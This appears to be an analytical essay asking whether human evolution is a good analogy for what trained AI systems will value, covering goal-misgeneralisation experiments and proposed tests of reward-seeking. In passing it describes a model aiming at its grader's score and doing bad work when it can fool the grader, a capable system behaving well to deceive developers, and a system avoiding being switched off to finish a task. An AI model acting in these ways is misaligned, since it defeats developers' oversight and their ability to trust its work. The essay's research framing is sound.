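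In an earlier essay, Pope gave human learning fifteen times the weight of evolution as evidence about what AI systems will value, though he later shifted much of the weight to experiments on AI itself. His colleague Alex Turner theorizes that people learn to value whatever they are thinking about when a reward arrives. On this theory, a child who enjoys a lollipop comes to value lollipops because the child is thinking about the lollipop at the time.

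Pope's objection works well for learned values, such as a love of dogs. It works less well for hunger and sexual desire, which are inherited and much the same in foragers and office workers. Sex can also stop leading to reproduction within a single person's life. A man who has a vasectomy at forty has the same brain afterwards and still wants sex.

But comparing training with a lifetime also changes the criterion, because a brain learns from pleasure and pain, not from births. Sex is presumably as pleasant after a vasectomy as before, so contraception no longer shows someone departing from the criterion. People who turn down pleasure are better examples. A patient who injects semaglutide knows that cake will tempt her less, and most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed someone they loved. Pope, who gives the button example, agrees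 that people don't simply pursue what their brains reward, but he thinks their values stay fairly close to what they have found rewarding. If he is right, human learning supports the weak claim but gives much less support to the strong one.

Nobody in the Pleistocene had the idea of genetic fitness. Selection can only favour traits that vary, so if no ancestor wanted fitness as such, selection could not favour wanting it. A language model, however, can understand the criterion it is being trained to meet while training is still under way. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* points out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can define inclusive fitness and list what people would want in an ideal dog, while no dog's genome contains such a list.

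An agent can understand a criterion without wanting to meet it. The woman of forty knows roughly what selection favoured and doesn't care. Soares notes that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but he wouldn't expect a much cleverer chimpanzee to be more willing to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of fitness. Some people object to the whole argument on the grounds that evolution never wanted anything, so nobody can have disappointed it. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* accepts this but replies that an AI system might be just as indifferent to its makers' wishes.

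Timing weakens the argument from these examples more than any other difference does. People learned about fitness long after selection had shaped their drives, and the knowledge could not change those drives. A model can have the relevant concept while training is still changing its motives, so training can reward it for acting on that concept. However, the model could also work out how the scoring works and aim for the score, which no human ancestor could have done.

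Sotala thinks natural selection favoured different traits at different times, whereas developers who want a system to classify pictures can reward correct classification throughout training. He would therefore expect the system to do what its training rewarded more reliably than people do what selection favoured. He adds that people still want most of the things selection shaped them to want, including children, so human history might even be weak evidence that an AI system's values would last.

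One commenter answered that a shifting environment can still produce a stable result. In a changing climate, for example, selection can consistently favour the rule "long if cold, otherwise short" for animals' fur. Even a fixed criterion may not produce the intended result, because training rewards every rule that gives the same answers as the intended one on the training examples. If snow appears in all the wolf pictures and no others, a system that detects snow will score as well as one that detects wolves.

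Leo Gao raised a different difficulty, that a want can stay the same while the behaviour it produces becomes unrecognisable. People have always feared death and cared about their families, but for most of history these motives could not lead anyone to eradicate a disease. Once people learned how diseases work, they eliminated smallpox within a short time. Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have understood the motive and might have cheered. The familiar motive is reassuring in the case of smallpox, but developers care about what a system does as well as whether its motives are familiar.

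The criterion for a language model isn't really fixed either, since developers train it to predict text, then to satisfy raters, and often to solve problems that a computer can check. But developers, unlike natural selection, can choose what to train for. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares them to dog breeders, who have produced animals that seldom attack people unprompted and have lower resting levels of stress hormones than wolves. Even so, the essay describes hypothetical superintelligent dogs that replace humans with better owners. Soares grants that people who foresee these problems have a better chance than natural selection had. The ability to choose therefore weakens the argument, but only for problems that developers foresee.

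Language models first learn to predict a vast amount of human text, and evolution has no equivalent of this training. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this makes AI systems more inclined to care about human ideas, but they don't think it helps much. They compare it to monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typing errors corrected, than the complete works of Shakespeare, but still won't produce it. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* adds that predicting many people takes different machinery from being one of them. For example, a model can predict what drunk people say without being drunk.

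The comparison with monkeys is misleading, because a model learns human concepts from billions of examples rather than hitting on them by chance. But the point about drunkenness is good, since a model can describe kindness without being kind. Further training has to connect the concept to what the model does. This can work, as when a model recognises a user's delusion and gently questions it. But if the model has also learned to please people, it may agree with the delusion instead. Starting from human writing makes the right concepts available, which weakens the argument, though nobody knows by how much.

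Selection never stops, but developers usually freeze a model's parameters before releasing it. The model then keeps whatever wants it has, even if they lead to bad results in new circumstances. This strengthens the comparison with humans, since a person's inherited drives don't evolve during her life either. But developers can retrain a model within months, while selection would need many generations to raise human fertility again. Developers first have to notice that something is wrong, and MIRI's list includes the risk that a very capable system might deliberately behave well to deceive them. Human drives offer no guidance about this, because selection involved no observers for humans to deceive.

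### Whether the analogy is still useful

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts the weak claim that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. It denies that evolution supports anything stronger, mainly because better evidence now exists. According to the essay, a broad comparison with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, but researchers can now train systems and observe what they do in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, someone estimating the casualties of a future war might start with the average for past wars, but that average would hardly matter once she knew who was fighting and with what weapons.

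Some of the essay's readers defended the argument. One wrote that its core is abstract and uses evolution only as an example. If someone adjusts a system with very many parts until it scores well, the score doesn't show how the system achieves it, so it is unsafe to infer what the system will do outside its training without studying it further. Another reader suggested that a person's reward circuitry and learned values would make a better example than evolution, though experiments on the models themselves would be better still.

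Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it is hard to infer from a good training score how an AI system will behave outside training. But their argument also needs the behaviour to be bad, and that does not follow. For readers who already accept the first point, the examples of contraception and ice cream add little except a memorable illustration.

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues from the same biology that AI systems have acquired preferences but no inherent values, and therefore no wish to dominate or eliminate anyone. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, and in his view its values exist to serve that process. They substitute for natural selection by steering the organism away from what would kill it, as when a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. An AI model doesn't maintain itself. If the electricity failed,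 it would stop without trying to restore the supply. Developers and users also favour useful models, not ones that survive and reproduce. Heylighen worries more that AI systems will be too eager to please and will encourage users' unhealthy beliefs.

He is right that AI systems lack the usual source of human ambition. If an AI system sought power, it would not be because its ancestors had competed for food and mates. But an acquired preference can be as persistent as an inherited one, and it can guide new plans. For example, the old saver acquired his thrift, and it still leads him to find another bank when his closes.

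A system could protect itself without having a drive to survive. A man on his way to catch a train looks before he crosses the road because he won't catch it if a bus hits him. A system with a long task to finish could have the same kind of reason to avoid being switched off. Heylighen rejects this idea because an agent would have to evaluate far more possible outcomes than any computer could handle. But people can't evaluate every outcome either, and they still check for traffic before crossing a road.

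### What trained systems pursue

Pope's objection suggests a good experiment, in which researchers train a system, freeze its parameters, and test it in a new setting where the criterion no longer coincides with something that accompanied it during training. Several groups did this in the early 2020s and called the resulting failures goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent but pursues the wrong goal.

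Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the best-known examples in 2022, using small networks trained by reinforcement learning to play simple computer games. In one game, an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles well, so it had kept its skill at the game.

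Another of their games is closer to the question about means and ends. Agents moved through a maze containing keys and chests. They earned a reward for each chest they opened, and opening a chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the best strategy was to collect every key and use it to open a chest. The researchers then put the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Half of the keys were now useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them, often before opening the remaining chests.

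For example, with three chests and six keys, an agent needs only three keys. Fetching a fourth delays its reward and gains it nothing. An agent that pursued keys only to open chests, and took the new ratio of keys to chests into account, would not collect a fourth.

This behaviour may be closer to an evolved drive than to an instrumental goal that became an end in itself, although it looks like the latter. The agents may never have represented opening chests as an end. Keys were scarce in training, so picking one up nearly always led to a reward, and training could have favoured an attraction to keys directly, as selection favoured a liking for food. The agents also reached keys in mazes they had not seen before, so they were not just repeating a fixed sequence of movements.

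These results confirm the weak claim in a trained network, without any appeal to evolution. They also show that developers can respond by changing the training levels. When the coin was in a random place in even a small share of them, the agents ran past it much less often. No one could have made a similar change to the conditions in which humans evolved. But the researchers knew to separate the coin from its usual location, and developers of a large model may not know what to separate. The agents were also far too simple to understand that they had a reward function, so they could not have aimed at reward itself.

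A large language model can understand that it is being scored, so it could aim at the score. This would be hard to notice because the grader used in training usually rewards much the same behaviour that users and developers want. A model that behaves well could therefore be trying to satisfy any of them. Researchers could separate these aims by teaching a model that its grader and its users prefer different things. If the model believed that its grader preferred long answers and its users preferred short ones, the length of its answers would indicate which it was trying to please.

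Varied training might encourage a model to aim at the score, because it favours strategies that work on many kinds of task. Suppose a model has 1,000 training episodes. If they all involve the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can be rewarded up to 1,000 times. If they are divided equally among 100 kinds of task, each specialised trick can be rewarded at most 10 times, but a general strategy of working out what the grader scores highly can still be rewarded 1,000 times. Varied training therefore exposes specialised mistakes, such as running to the right-hand end of every level, but it also gives this general strategy an advantage. Sincerely trying to do each task well is a general strategy too, so the example doesn't show that varied training must produce reward-seeking.

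Models of why drives evolve lead to a similar expectation. In Samuelson and Swinkels's account, an animal needs a separate liking for food only because it is bad at judging what food will do for it. A simple agent in a maze is also bad at judging consequences, and an attraction to keys serves it well until the proportions change. An AI model that can predict its grader accurately needs such substitutes less.

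A trained system could still have both kinds of motive. It might have come to like confident answers early in training, because they usually scored well, and later learned to look for signs of what the grader wants. The two motives would produce the same confident answer in an ordinary test, and different answers only if the model came to believe that this grader preferred answers that express doubt.

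If trained systems mostly pursue things that went with reward, they resemble people, who want sex and respect and mostly don't pursue fitness. The argument from evolution would then have described them correctly. If they mostly pursue reward itself, they are more like Papineau's super-brain, and people are a poor guide to what the systems want. That would count against the fifth step of the argument, but it would still be a problem for developers, who use the score only because it usually goes with good work. A system that pursued the score itself would do bad work whenever it could fool the grader. Human drives can't illustrate this second gap, between what developers intend and what they reward, because nobody chose fitness as a measure of something they wanted.

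Nobody has followed human sexual desire from its beginning to see whether it ever depended on beliefs about conception, but experiments on AI can also answer the equivalent question about a trained behaviour. Developers could save copies of a model throughout its training, teach every copy that graders no longer reward the behaviour, and see which copies stop. If the early copies stopped and the later ones continued, even when continuing reduced their reward, the behaviour would have started as a means to reward and later stopped depending on it. If no copy stopped, the behaviour would be more like hunger, which does not start as a means to something else.
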